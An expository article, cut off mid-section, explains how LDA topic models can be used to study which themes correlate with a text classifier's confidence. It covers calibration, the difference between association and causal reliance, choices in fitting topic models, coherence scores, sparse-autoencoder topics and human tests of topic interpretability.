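# Using Topic Models to Study What Text Classifiers Have Learned

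## Text classifiers, topic models and the question the method asks

A text classifier is a trained model that assigns a document to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam for email. A topic model is a statistical model that finds groups of words, called topics, that tend to occur in the same documents in a collection, and estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic. The two are normally used for different purposes, but since 2019 a few researchers have used topic models to study classifiers. They fit a topic model to a collection, run the classifier on documents of the same kind, and look for topics that correlate with its predictions. The classifier is typically a neural network with millions of weights, and it gives no readable explanation of why it assigned a document to one class rather than another.

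### What a classifier outputs

Most classifiers attach a probability to each class. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, show the arithmetic on a short film review, using logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Six numbers stand for the review: it has three words from a list of positive words, two from a list of negative words, the word "no" (counted as 1), three first- or second-person pronouns, no exclamation mark (counted as 0), and a length whose logarithm is 4.19. Each number has a weight. In practice the classifier learns the weights from labelled examples; here the textbook simply supplies them, along with a constant of 0.1. The weighted sum is

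2.5·3 − 5.0·2 − 1.2·1 + 0.5·3 + 2.0·0 + 0.7·4.19 + 0.1 = 0.833

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any such score into a number between 0 and 1. Since σ(0.833) is 0.70, the classifier gives the review a probability of 0.70 for "positive" and 0.30 for "negative". It predicts "positive" because 0.70 is above the usual boundary of 0.5. A neural network learns its own features instead of using the six handmade ones, but a network with two classes commonly ends with this same step.

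Prediction confidence, written p̂, is the probability that the classifier gives to the positive class, where "positive" is only a name for one of the two classes. If the positive class is "complaint", a review with p̂ = 0.03 has a very firm prediction of "not a complaint". Many authors define confidence differently. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) use the word for the probability of whichever class the model picks, which would be 0.97 for that review. The topic method needs p̂ because a theme can be associated with either class.

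A classifier with a confidence of 0.9 is not necessarily right nine times out of ten. A classifier is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, but Dhar and colleagues note that current language models tend to be overconfident. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured the mismatch in a fine-tuned model that routes messages and answers similar fixed-option questions. It answered 86.9% of 1,065 test items correctly, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 7.0 percentage points. They also trained the model on only 143 examples, but for as many update steps as with the full training set. Compared with ordinary training on those examples, accuracy rose by 1.9 points and the gap grew from 6.7 to 20.6 points. This result comes from a single run on synthetic data, but it shows that two classifiers with nearly equal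 accuracy can have very different confidence. Poor calibration is not a serious obstacle to studying what a classifier has learned, because p̂ describes the classifier even when it is a poor guide to the truth.

### The story behind a topic model

The standard topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) introduced in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*. Its generative story, an imaginary procedure for producing documents, defines the model mathematically and is the easiest way to understand it. Given a set of topics, each a probability distribution over the vocabulary, the procedure generates a document as follows.

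1. Draw the document's topic proportions, θ. These are shares that sum to one, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they come from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of shares.
2. For each word position, draw a topic, using θ as the probabilities.
3. Draw the word itself from that topic's distribution over the vocabulary, φ.

Each document has its own θ, and each topic has its own φ. (Blei and colleagues write β where many later authors write φ.) For example, a collection of restaurant reviews might have a vocabulary of only six words and three topics. The topic names are for the reader's convenience, and the model doesn't use them.

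| Word | φ for "food" | φ for "service" | φ for "price" |
|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| pasta | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| cold | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| waiter | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| bill | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| price | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.45 |

Suppose a ten-word review has topic proportions θ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for food, service and price. A typical run of the procedure draws the food topic five times, service three times and price twice. The words might be "soup", "soup", "pasta", "pasta" and "cold" from food, "waiter", "waiter" and "cold" from service, and "bill" and "price" from price. Another run with the same θ could easily draw food six times, service three times and price once.

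The probability of any word in a document is the sum, over topics, of the topic's share of the document times the word's probability in that topic. For "cold" in this review, it is 0.5·0.20 + 0.3·0.10 + 0.2·0.01 = 0.132. The "food" topic contributes 0.10 of that, so a "cold" in this review comes from "food" with probability 0.10/0.132, or about 76%. In a review that is mostly about the staff, with θ = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the sum is 0.101. The "service" topic contributes 0.08 of that, so a "cold" there comes from "service" with probability 79%. LDA can assign the same word to different topics depending on the other words in the document, which a fixed word list cannot do.

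LDA ignores word order, a simplification known as the bag-of-words assumption. It treats "the soup was cold, the waiter was not" and "the waiter was cold, the soup was not" as the same document. A modern classifier uses word order, so the topic model starts with less information than the classifier it is meant to help describe.

In practice, only the words are observed, and an algorithm uses them to infer the θ and φ that plausibly produced them. In *Introduction to Probabilistic Topic Models*, Blei fitted 100 topics to 17,000 articles from the journal *Science*. The articles carried no subject labels or keywords. For an article on how many genes an organism needs to survive, only a handful of the topics had a noticeable share. One of them had "human", "genome", "dna", "genetic" and "genes" as its top words, meaning the words with the highest probability in the topic. Whether a topic matches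 a theme that a person would recognise still has to be checked each time. In the original paper, Blei and colleagues say they call the distributions "topics" to help intuition, and add that "we make no epistemological claims regarding these latent variables" beyond their use in representing sets of words.

### From single words to themes

Suppose a restaurant chain has a classifier that flags complaints, and an analyst wants to know whether it has learned from its training data to use complaints about service. The common explanation tools score single words. They estimate how far each word pushed the output up or down, for example by computing Shapley values, and return a ranked list, with "cold" perhaps at 0.12 and "waiter" at 0.08. This list doesn't quite show whether complaints about service, as a topic, affect the classifier's output.

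Several groups have objected to word lists. Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *TopEx*, object that with tens of thousands of distinct tokens, nobody can tell from a list how two models differ. Georgara, Valoor and Ramchurn (2026), in *ProToMEx*, point out that a single ranking of important features can mix separate reasons, as when a bank's model refuses one loan because of low income combined with high debt and another because of unstable employment. Yan, He and Gui (2022), in *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification*, go further and argue that an explanation by words or phrases alone cannot be faithful to the model, because neural networks build larger meanings out of words.

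The objection about volume is fair but easy to meet by adding up the word scores within each theme, as Havaldar and colleagues do. The objection about faithfulness is more serious, but Yan and colleagues respond to it with a new classifier that has topics built in, which is little help to someone who wants to understand a classifier they already have. Word scores also have the advantage that they generally come from the classifier's own computation or from its response to altered input, while the topic method in its basic form uses neither.

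The topic method comes from *Predicting In-game Actions from Interviews of NBA Players* (Oved, Feder and Reichart; preprint October 2019, journal version 2020). Oved and colleagues had trained classifiers to predict basketball players' actions in a game from interviews, and wanted to know whether the predictions were related to the players' emotional state. No obvious set of words represents emotional state, so they described the interviews by LDA topics and looked for the topics associated with the classifiers' confidence. As far as they knew, nobody had proposed this for neural text classifiers before. Rosenman, Feder and colleagues later turned the method into software, *Interpreting Blackbox Text Classifiers with LDA-Based Topic Models*, and presented it at a workshop of EMNLP 2020, a conference on language processing. Georgara and colleagues also describe their work as the first successful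 use of topic models to explain any black-box classifier after training, but they work with tables of features, and Oved and colleagues had used topic models to explain text classifiers seven years earlier.

In the restaurant example, with 1,000 reviews and three topics, the method produces a table with one row per review and four columns. Three columns hold the review's shares of "food", "service" and "price", and the fourth holds the classifier's p̂. The analyst then asks which shares tend to be high where p̂ is high.

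### Why the topic model counts as external

The first three columns of that table do not depend on the fourth, because LDA receives only the text, not class labels, classifier outputs or internal weights. The same topics can therefore be used to study two different classifiers. Oved and colleagues used one set of topics to describe a classifier built on an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes text in sequence, and another built on BERT, a pretrained language model. Havaldar and colleagues likewise used common topics to compare DistilRoBERTa, a compact relative of BERT, with GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI. If "service" correlates with one classifier's confidence but not another's on the same reviews, the difference must come from the classifiers, because the "service" column is the same for both.

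In *ProToMEx*, by contrast, Georgara and colleagues turn each case into an artificial document whose "words" are its feature values and the label the classifier gave it. They repeat the label several times to give it more weight. LDA then groups feature values with labels. This gives a compact summary of one classifier, and may well be the better design for that purpose. But a second classifier would need its own topics, and because the labels help to form the topics, finding that a topic goes with a label is not much of a discovery.

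Because topics are an external description of the text, they may divide it along lines that make no difference to the classifier, while the classifier responds to something that no topic represents, such as negation or punctuation. *Topics to Avoid* (2019), a paper on removing unwanted signals from text classifiers, notes that LDA topics make poor features for classification and sometimes encode things that are not topical. Oved and colleagues point out that if the topics predicted the outcome as well as the neural network did, one could drop the network and use the topics, which are easier to read. Usually they do not, so one has to measure how much of the classifier's behaviour the topics account for.

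Topics that are "external" to a classifier can still be connected to it. Oved and colleagues fitted their topics to the interviews in the classifiers' training set, so any quirk of that collection could shape both models.

### Association and reliance

The analyst's table could be read as evidence of association or of reliance. An association is a statistical link, across documents, between a topic's proportion and the classifier's confidence. For example, reviews with more "service" tend to have a higher p̂. Reliance is causal. A classifier relies on a theme if changing that theme in the text, and nothing else, would change the output. The table shows association directly but does not establish reliance, and a small invented example shows how much the two can differ.

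Suppose the complaint classifier responds only to exclamation marks. Its score is 2 if the review has one and −2 if it has none, so p̂ is 0.88 or 0.12. Suppose also that 70% of the reviews mostly about service contain an exclamation mark, compared with 20% of those mostly about food. The average p̂ is then 0.7·0.88 + 0.3·0.12 = 0.65 for the service reviews and 0.27 for the food reviews. An analyst who reports that "service" goes with predicted complaints is correct. Yet if someone removes every mention of the staff from a review but leaves the exclamation mark, p̂ stays at 0.88. If someone removes only the mark, p̂ drops to 0.12, while θ does not change, because preparing text for a topic model usually strips punctuation. The exclamation mark is a confounder, meaning that it is linked to both the topic and the prediction and so produces an association between them even though the classifier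 does not rely on the topic.

A classifier can also respond strongly to a theme when the table shows almost no association. Suppose praise for the staff sharply lowers p̂ and criticism sharply raises it. LDA may well put both kinds of remark under "service". If the collection holds about as much praise as criticism, average p̂ hardly changes with the topic's share. A missing association is therefore weak evidence that a theme does not affect the classifier.

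A classifier's reliance on a theme can itself be the fault an analyst is looking for. In *Topics to Avoid*, the task was to identify a writer's first language, and the words most strongly tied to each language were mostly about subject matter. A classifier could do well using such words and learn little about how speakers of the language write. The paper treats them as superficial features that a classifier should unlearn. The analyst's table could look exactly the same for a classifier that takes this kind of shortcut and for one that responds to something else that correlates with the subject. The analyst can tell them apart by changing the text.

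Even the researchers who introduced the method did not always keep the two statements apart. In their abstract, Oved and colleagues describe interpreting predictions "in terms of correlated topics", which is a claim of association. In their conclusion, they say the same correlations are "revealing that the model has successfully learned task specific representations", which is much more than correlations can establish. Rosenman and colleagues are more cautious on their software page, where they describe the topics as correlated with confidence and say the topics "may give insights on the prediction process".

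An analysis that aims at reliance needs four steps, of which the 2019 study carried out the first three:

1. Fit topics to the text alone and estimate each document's θ.
2. Check whether the topics hold together as themes, and name those that do.
3. Measure the association between each topic's proportion and p̂.
4. Test reliance by changing a theme in the text, leaving the rest alone, and running the classifier again.

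## Fitting the topic model

To fit LDA, the analyst has to choose a collection of texts, a way of turning each text into a list of words, a number of topics, two prior settings and a random starting point. All of these choices affect the topic proportions that the analyst later compares with p̂, and few have a standard answer.

### The collection

The restaurant chain's analyst could fit the topic model to the classifier's training reviews, the reviews whose predictions need explaining, or a larger set of unlabeled reviews.

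Topics fitted to the training texts describe the material the classifier learned from. If complaints about parking were common in training, there will probably be a parking topic even if recent reviews hardly mention it. Oved and colleagues fitted their topics this way. The confidences should still come from reviews outside the training set, because a neural network can partly memorise its training examples, and its p̂ for them then reflects their labels as well as their text.

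The software by Rosenman and colleagues instead fits the topics to the texts it explains. According to its documentation, *LDA Explanation*, the analyst passes in the texts and the classifier's confidence for each, and LDA runs on those same texts. The topics then suit the documents closely, but a few hundred reviews may be too few for good topics. The later test is also less independent because, although LDA never receives the confidences, the analyst has them and can easily keep refitting with new settings until some topic correlates strongly. In causal research on texts, the usual safeguard is to split the documents, learn the topics on one part and infer topics only for the other (Breuer, 2025, *E-LDA*).

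A larger unlabelled collection mainly improves the topics themselves. According to *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024), when documents are fairly long and the number of topics is fixed, the lowest achievable error in the topics' word distributions is roughly proportional to √(p/(Nn)), where p is the vocabulary size, n the number of documents and N the number of words in each. Quadrupling the number of documents therefore halves this error. The extra texts should be of the same kind as those to be explained, because LDA fitted to a million reviews of every sort of business might well produce one topic for restaurants and none for slow service. For restaurant reviews, the best choice is usually a large unlabelled set that excludes the reviews to be explained.

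### Preparing the words

Rosenman and colleagues' software lowercases the text and removes punctuation, stop words (very common words such as "the" and "and") and words shorter than three letters. The length rule removes "no", and standard stop-word lists usually include "not", so a review loses much of its negation before the topic model is fitted.

Stop words take up much of the probability in every topic unless at least some of them are removed. Words common only in a particular collection, such as "restaurant" here, are a harder case. Schofield, Magnusson and Mimno (2017), in *Pulling Out the Stops*, found that removing such words after fitting gives similar results to removing them before, and is more transparent. But deleting a word from the displayed topics does not change the topic proportions θ, which still include its occurrences, so an analyst who wants proportions without "restaurant"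 has to recompute them.

LDA learns from words that occur together, so it can learn little from rare words. Jiang (2026), in *Moment-Based Inference for Regression with Latent Dirichlet Covariates*, kept only words found in at least 40 documents, which left 1,771 words for 5,409 economics abstracts. But a classifier may respond strongly to a rare word. "Salmonella" might occur in five reviews and determine the prediction in all of them, so it's worth keeping a list of the removed words.

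Names of staff and branches tend to produce topics about particular people or places instead of subject matter. If the Leeds branch gets many complaints, a topic built around "Leeds" could correlate with p̂ and be mistaken for a theme. Removing names avoids this but hides information the classifier may well use. A reasonable compromise is to leave names out of the topic model and record the branch in a separate column of the analyst's table.

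Document length matters too. *Understanding the Limiting Factors of Topic Modeling via Posterior Contraction Analysis* (2014) describes researchers splitting books into pages and pooling tweets by the same user into longer documents. Pooling helps because short texts contain very few word pairs for LDA to learn from (*Short Text Topic Modeling Techniques, Applications, and Performance*, 2019). But the classifier gives one p̂ per review, so after fitting topics to pooled reviews, the analyst still has to estimate θ for each review separately.

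### Priors and the random seed

A common fitting algorithm, Gibbs sampling, starts by giving every word in every document a random topic. It then goes through the words many times and redraws each word's topic. It is more likely to draw a topic if many other words in the document currently have it, and if the word is common in that topic. Words that appear in the same documents gradually end up in the same topics.

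The priors are the settings of LDA's Dirichlet distributions. The prior on θ usually has one value, α, for every topic. A small α favours documents with a few dominant topics, and a large α favours even mixtures. (A second prior does the same for the words within a topic.) Once the algorithm has assigned a document's N words to K topics, the usual estimate of a topic's share is

θₖ = (nₖ + α) / (N + Kα)

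where nₖ is the number of words assigned to topic k. Take the ten-word review with five words from "food", three from "service" and two from "price". With three topics and α = 1, the food share is 6/13, or 0.46. With 50 topics and the same α, it is 6/60, or 0.10, and the 47 topics without a single word in the review get 78% of it between them. Lowering α to 0.1 raises the food share to 0.34, but the empty topics still get 31%.

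Setting α = 1 is a bad choice for short documents and many topics, though Breuer calls it the usual uninformative choice. It is better to estimate α from the text. Jiang did this for the economics abstracts and found α values that sum to 5.09 across 15 topics, an average of about 0.34 per topic.

The random seed fixes the starting topics and all later draws. It matters because exact inference in LDA is NP-hard even with two topics, as Breuer notes, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Practical algorithms instead find a solution that is good compared with similar ones, and a different seed can lead to a different solution.

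### Choosing the number of topics by coherence

A common way to choose the number of topics is to fit models with, say, 10, 20, 30 and 40 topics and pick the one with the highest average coherence. One standard coherence score uses normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

NPMI(v, w) = log[ p(v, w) / (p(v) · p(w)) ] / ( −log p(v, w) )

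Here p(v) is the share of text windows in a reference collection that contain the word v, and p(v, w) is the share that contain both words. The score is 1 for words that only occur together, 0 for words that occur together as often as they would by chance, and −1 for words that never occur together.

Suppose the top three words of the "service" topic are "waiter", "bill" and "cold", which occur in 100, 80 and 50 of 1,000 windows.

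| Pair | Windows with both | Expected by chance | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiter, bill | 20 | 8 | 0.23 |
| waiter, cold | 10 | 5 | 0.15 |
| bill, cold | 2 | 4 | −0.11 |

For the top row, the calculation is log(0.02/0.008) / −log(0.02) = 0.916/3.912 = 0.23. The topic's coherence is 0.09, the average over the pairs. In practice, scores use more words. *Repeatability is not recovery* (Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) used the top ten words of each topic, which make 45 pairs, and windows of ten words.

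They also tested whether NPMI finds the right number of topics, using simulated collections with ten topics each. NPMI peaked at ten when the topics shared no words, but generally peaked at fewer when they overlapped, as topics in real text do. A broad topic that merges two narrower ones can still have top words that often occur together.

In *Choosing the Number of Topics in LDA Models*, Bystrov, Naboka-Krell and colleagues (2022) tested another coherence score, based on how often documents that contain one of a topic's top words also contain another. They simulated collections modelled on journal articles, conference abstracts and technology news, with 38, 12 and 70 topics respectively. Choosing by coherence gave medians of 50, 2 and 81 topics, where 2 was the lowest number allowed. The singular Bayesian information criterion, which weighs a model's fit to the words against its complexity,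 came much closer, with medians of 40, 12 and 66.

Coherence is therefore a weak guide to the number of topics, even if it tracks human judgement well. Real text usually has no true number of topics, and the model needs to separate the themes the analyst is asking about. If 10 topics put slow service and rude staff together and 30 topics separate them, an analyst who cares about the difference needs the larger model, even if its average coherence is slightly lower. A sensible procedure is to use coherence to rule out poor models and then read the topics in the rest. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025), which used topics to extract concepts of openness, followed a similar procedure. The basketball study had 36 topics.

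The analyst should choose the number of topics without looking at p̂. Jiang chose 15 topics for the economics abstracts using only the words in a separate tenth of the documents, not the citation counts the topics were meant to help explain.

### Short documents and errors in θ

More documents improve the estimates of the topics, but a review's topic proportions still have to be estimated from the words in that review. According to *Recent Advances in Text Analysis*, the best achievable error in the documents' topic proportions is of the order √(K/N), for K topics and N words per document. Halving this error takes four times as many words per document, regardless of the number of documents.

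Suppose the underlying share of the "service" topic in a review is 0.3. Even if the analyst knew which topic every word came from, the observed share in a review of N words would have a standard deviation of √(0.3 · 0.7/N), which is 0.14 for 10 words and 0.05 for 100. In practice the algorithm also has to estimate each word's topic, which adds further error.

Errors of this kind can distort a regression that uses θ to predict something else. Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, work out the effect for a simple share, such as the proportion of a month's newspaper articles that mention policy uncertainty. When every document has N words, the estimated slope tends towards the true slope multiplied by

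Var(θ) / ( Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)]/N )

If the service share averages 0.3 across reviews with a standard deviation of 0.2, then Var(θ) is 0.04 and E[θ(1 − θ)] is 0.17. The factor is 0.70 for 10-word reviews, which shrinks the slope by 30%, and 0.96 for 100-word reviews.

Jiang simulated the problem with ten topics and 100-word documents, using the true topics and estimating only each document's proportions, by least squares. The regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the true coefficient 61% of the time with 3,000 documents and 27% of the time with 15,000, because adding documents narrowed the intervals without moving their centres closer to the truth. Jiang notes that the average of θ under a correctly specified model would not have this bias, so the result depends partly on the least-squares estimate.

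The results do not carry over to classifiers directly, because both analyses assume that the outcome depends on the underlying θ and that the words are only evidence about it. A classifier computes p̂ from the words themselves. If a review with an underlying service share of 0.3 happens to have five service words out of ten, 0.5 is arguably the more relevant number. The loss of slope should then be smaller than the formula suggests. However, the analyst still doesn't know which topic each word belongs to. This problem is worst in short reviews, which have few other words to show whether "cold" refers to the soup or the waiter. A simple check is to repeat the analysis on the longer reviews alone.

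### Refitting with other seeds and topic numbers

To check whether a topic depends on the seed, the analyst refits the model with several other seeds and looks for the same topic in each run. Topic numbers are arbitrary, so topic 4 in one run may be topic 17 in the next. Magsarjav and colleagues compare every topic in one run with every topic in another and match the most similar ones. A simple measure of similarity is the Jaccard index, the number of top words two topics share divided by the number of distinct words across the two lists. For two lists of ten words, the index is 8/12, or 0.67, if they share eight words and 5/15, or 0.33, if they share five.

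*The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) points out that two topic models can have topics that look different and still arrange the documents in the same way. Since the analyst's table contains proportions rather than top words, it makes sense to also correlate the "service" column from one run with the matching column from another. The same paper compared sets of ten LDA models that differed only in the seed and found that the seed mattered more with 5 topics than with 200, so a model with few topics is not necessarily stable.

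Changing the number of topics takes a little more care because a topic can split. If "service" becomes "slow service" and "rude staff" when the number rises from 20 to 30, the analyst can add the two new columns and compare the sum with the old column. A close match means the theme is still present. If "service" appears in only two of ten runs, it is a poor basis for claims about the classifier.

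Refitting LDA with different seeds can reveal unstable topics, but a topic that appears in every fit can still be wrong. Magsarjav and colleagues fitted LDA 50 times to each of 50 simulated collections, and the fitted topics were generally more similar to one another than to the topics that had generated the text. The exception was collections whose topics shared no words, where LDA recovered the top words well.

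### Alternatives to LDA

Newer methods group document embeddings (lists of numbers a neural network produces to represent a text), use language models to write the topics, or change how LDA is solved. Their outputs for a single review differ, which matters because the topic method needs a share for every topic.

| Method | Result for one review | Topic proportions? |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | A share for every topic | Yes |
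| Clustering of embeddings, such as BERTopic | One cluster or none | No, only a label |
| Topics written by language models, such as Agentopic | Named topics with written reasons | No, only labels |
| E-LDA | A topic for every word | Yes, by counting the words |
| Sparse autoencoder | A strength for every feature | Yes, after dividing by the total, but these are shares of the embedding |

If each review has only a cluster label, a review that is half about food and half about service has to go in one cluster. The analyst can then compare average p̂ between clusters, but cannot test whether p̂ rises as a review says more about service.

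Clustering uses embeddings, which can reflect word order and meaning that LDA ignores, but its results still depend on the random seed. *TriTopic* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports an adjusted Rand index of about 0.72 between runs of standard implementations, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance-level agreement.

*Agentopic* (Kok-Shun, Chan et al., 2026) uses language-model agents to propose topics for news articles, review them and arrange them in a hierarchy. When given the five BBC news categories in advance, the system sorted articles with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.95, compared with 0.93 for LDA and 0.98 for BERTopic. BERTopic's score relied on a classifier trained on the category labels, so this is a weak test of finding topics. Without preset categories, the system produced 2,045 topics for 2,225 articles. An analyst would have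 to use a higher level of the hierarchy, because a topic that covers one or two articles can't show any association.

E-LDA stays closest to the original model. Breuer's algorithm starts with a large set of candidate topics, for example one for each vocabulary word, built from the words that often occur with it. It links each document to a few of these topics and assigns each word in the document to the linked topic that gives it the highest probability. At each step, it adds the link that most improves the total log probability. Breuer proves that the total gain over a baseline in which no document has a real topic is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain for the same number of links. The algorithm can assign topics to each new document independently of the others, which suits the split between fitting and testing.

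A drawback of this simplification is that E-LDA would assign "cold" to "food", where the word is more probable, in any review linked to both "food" and "service". LDA would be more likely to assign it to "service" if the review was mostly about the staff.

Breuer measured coherence on three datasets using each topic's top five words. The best version of E-LDA had average scores 2.5 to 4.2 times closer to zero, the ideal value, than ordinary LDA. This is less impressive than it looks, because E-LDA builds topics from words that occur together, which is also what coherence measures. Breuer replies that another version, built directly from the coherence formula, scored poorly. That is a fair point, but it doesn't settle whether E-LDA's topics are more useful to a reader.

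### Topics from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that rebuilds an embedding from a small number of features, chosen from thousands. Each feature has a fixed direction, and its activation is how strongly it contributes. Researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders to study how language models work internally. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) argues that these networks are better understood as topic models.

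Their argument starts with a generative process like LDA's, but it draws contributions instead of words. For each contribution, it picks a topic using θ, takes a direction close to that topic's direction, and multiplies it by a random strength. The document's embedding, D, is the sum of the contributions plus random noise.

The equivalence needs three assumptions. There must be very many contributions, each very small, so that their total stays finite. All contributions from a topic must point in exactly the same direction. And given θ, the total strengths of different topics must be independent. The embedding is then D = Wa + noise, where the columns of W are the topic directions and aₖ = s · θₖ, with s the document's total strength. If the prior on s is exponential with rate β and all values of θ are equally likely beforehand, the most probable a is the one that minimises

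‖D − Wa‖² / (2σ²) + β · Σaₖ, with every aₖ ≥ 0

where σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the standard training objective of a sparse autoencoder, with an error term and a penalty on total activation. Activations of 3, 1 and 0 would correspond to proportions of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

The derivation of the equivalence is loose. At one step, Girrbach and Akata treat a parameter κ as large, so that the shares of strength in a document are close to its θ. Later they set κ to 1 to obtain the simple penalty, and at that value the shares can be far from θ. The result is a good reason to try using activations as topic proportions, but it doesn't guarantee that they estimate θ well.

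To get readable topics, Girrbach and Akata learn a word distribution for each autoencoder feature and merge similar features into the number of topics they want, which they can change without retraining. They compared the result with eight neural topic models on five text datasets, using a language model as judge. In one test, the judge had to pick out an intruder placed among five top words from a topic, which would happen by chance about 17% of the time. With 50 topics, the judge found the intruder 54% of the time for the autoencoder's topics and 45% for the best competitor's. With 500 topics, the figures were 40% and 32%. The autoencoder's topics also got higher ratings for how well their top words fit together, 77 out of 100 against 70 with 50 topics. Girrbach and Akata did not test LDA, so the results do not show that an analyst should replace it.

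Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that a feature's activation does not always match the topic's importance, and that embeddings also encode sentiment, style and document length. This is a problem when studying a complaint classifier, because a "topic" that partly measures negative sentiment would correlate with p̂ almost automatically, and the analyst could mistake this for a finding about service. LDA topics can also pick up sentiment through words such as "rude" and "awful", but the analyst can find those words and count them. LDA is still the better choice for a first analysis, and the analyst can then use an embedding-based method to check whether LDA missed a theme.

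## Checking what the topics mean before using them

LDA produces numbered topics, which a person then names "food", "service" or "price", usually by looking at the top ten words and thinking of a theme that would connect them. Gillings and Hardie (2022), in *The interpretation of topic models for scholarly analysis*, call this "eyeballing" and describe it as cursory and largely unsystematic. The restaurant chain can't use a correlation between topic 14 and p̂ until someone says what topic 14 is about. If the name is wrong, the chain will draw a false conclusion even though the correlation is correct.

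### How readers choose a name

Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Objectifying the Subjective*, asked 36 people to name topics and explain their choices. Each person named five LDA topics from one of three collections (research papers on language processing, US Senate speeches or programming questions). They saw only the 25 most probable words for each topic. The explanations suggest that people pick out a few familiar or striking words, guess a theme from them, then adjust the guess to fit the other words. The final name tends to stay close to the first guess.

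One Senate topic had "freedom", "religious" and "american" at the top and "cuba", "war" and "cuban" further down. One participant started from the first two words and chose "Religious Freedom in American Government", while doubting that the Cuban words belonged. Another started from "Cuban", "war" and "freedom" and chose "Spanish-American War", although the words about religion didn't fit. The speeches date from 2015 to 2017, so the second name is almost certainly wrong. Reading a few of the speeches would probably have shown this.

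Word order and current events also affected the names. One participant chose "Logical entailment" because "logical" and "entailment" came first. Another thought a topic about Russia was about the current war in Ukraine, although the participants knew that the speeches predated it by several years. In the same way, an analyst who knows that a classifier flags complaints could easily see complaints in any topic that contains "cold".

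### What the top words can hide

Some topics mix two themes. Another Senate topic contained "zika", "virus" and "ebola" along with "planned", "parenthood" and "abortion". One participant named it "Healthcare" and another "African Aid". Suppose a restaurant topic combines rude staff with difficult parking, and only the parking remarks go with a high p̂. If the analyst has named the topic "service", they will wrongly report that remarks about the staff go with a high p̂.

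Other topics follow a type of document or a particular source. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) describes two such topics found in *New York Times* articles. One had "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker" among its top words and came from property listings. The other had "condolences", "mourns" and "heartfelt" and came from death notices. Speakers can also affect a topic's top words. In the study by Hingmire and colleagues, a Senate topic on women's rights had "maryland" among its top words, probably because senators from Maryland spoke often on the subject. A correlation with such a topic might reflect one senator's style as much as the theme.

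The third problem is that a topic covers the whole vocabulary, and the top words may account for only a small part of its probability. Suppose the top ten words of "service" have a combined probability of 0.20. A 100-word review with a service share of 0.3 then has about 30 words from the topic, and on average only six of them are on the list. The other 24 count equally towards θ, but the person who named the topic never saw them. Kardos, Enevoldsen and Nielbo warn in *topicwizard* that the usual ten words give a "limited and biased picture", and their tool for displaying topic models also shows a larger word cloud and the documents. *Words Alone*, a critique written for humanities scholars, urges them to check topics against the underlying word counts.

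### Testing topics with intruders

In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues ran the first experiments on whether people can make sense of topics. They fitted three kinds of topic model, including LDA, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. Eight paid online workers did each task.

In the word-intrusion task, which Girrbach and Akata later gave to a language model, a rater looks for an intruder mixed in with a topic's five top words. The intruder has a low probability in that topic but a high one in another. For example, most people can spot "apple" among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". The topic's score is the share of raters who find the intruder. The top words of one *Times* topic were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight raters picked "taxis" as the intruder,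 although it belonged to the topic.

The topic-intrusion task tests the documents' topic proportions. A worker reads an article's title and opening sentences and sees four topics, each shown as eight words. Three have the highest proportions in the article, and the worker has to find the fourth, which has a low one. The score averages, over workers,

log θ(true intruder) − log θ(topic the worker chose)

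A correct choice scores 0. If the true intruder has a proportion of 0.01 and a worker picks a topic with 0.20, the score is log(0.01/0.20), or −3.0. If six workers choose correctly and two make this mistake, the average is −0.75. Articles on narrow subjects, such as the dance Lindy Hop, scored well, while "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce, scored badly.

Until then, researchers had mostly judged topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model gives to the words of documents it has not seen. The correlated topic model, an extension of LDA in which some topics tend to appear together, generally did best on this measure and worst on both human tasks. Across all the models, higher likelihood went with lower word-intrusion scores. Part of this may come from the test itself because, as Chang and colleagues note, an intruder for the correlated model may come from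 a closely related topic, which makes it harder to spot. Still, predicting unseen words well is not evidence that a model's topics are readable, so choosing the number of topics this way, as Jiang did for the economics abstracts, does not favour readable ones.

Topic intrusion is the more relevant test for the analyst's table because the table contains proportions. A topic can have ten words that clearly belong together and still have a high proportion in reviews that have little to do with those words.

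### The dispute over automatic coherence

Human tests are slow and expensive, so researchers looked for a score that a computer could calculate. NPMI coherence seemed to work, because early studies found that it correlated with human judgements of LDA and similar models. Researchers then largely stopped running human tests. In 2021, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues reviewed 40 papers on neural topic models that all claimed better coherence, and found no systematic human evaluation in any of them.

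They then ran the missing experiment with LDA and two neural models, using at least 15 people per topic for each task. One of the neural models had clearly the best NPMI scores. People were slightly better at finding intruders in that model's topics, but rated LDA's topics higher. Correlations between automatic scores and human judgements of individual topics ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the score, the task and the reference collection. Even with the best automatic scores, people saw no meaningful difference in about a fifth of the cases where the scores differed significantly between two sets of topics.

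Some of the widest disagreements show what the score misses:

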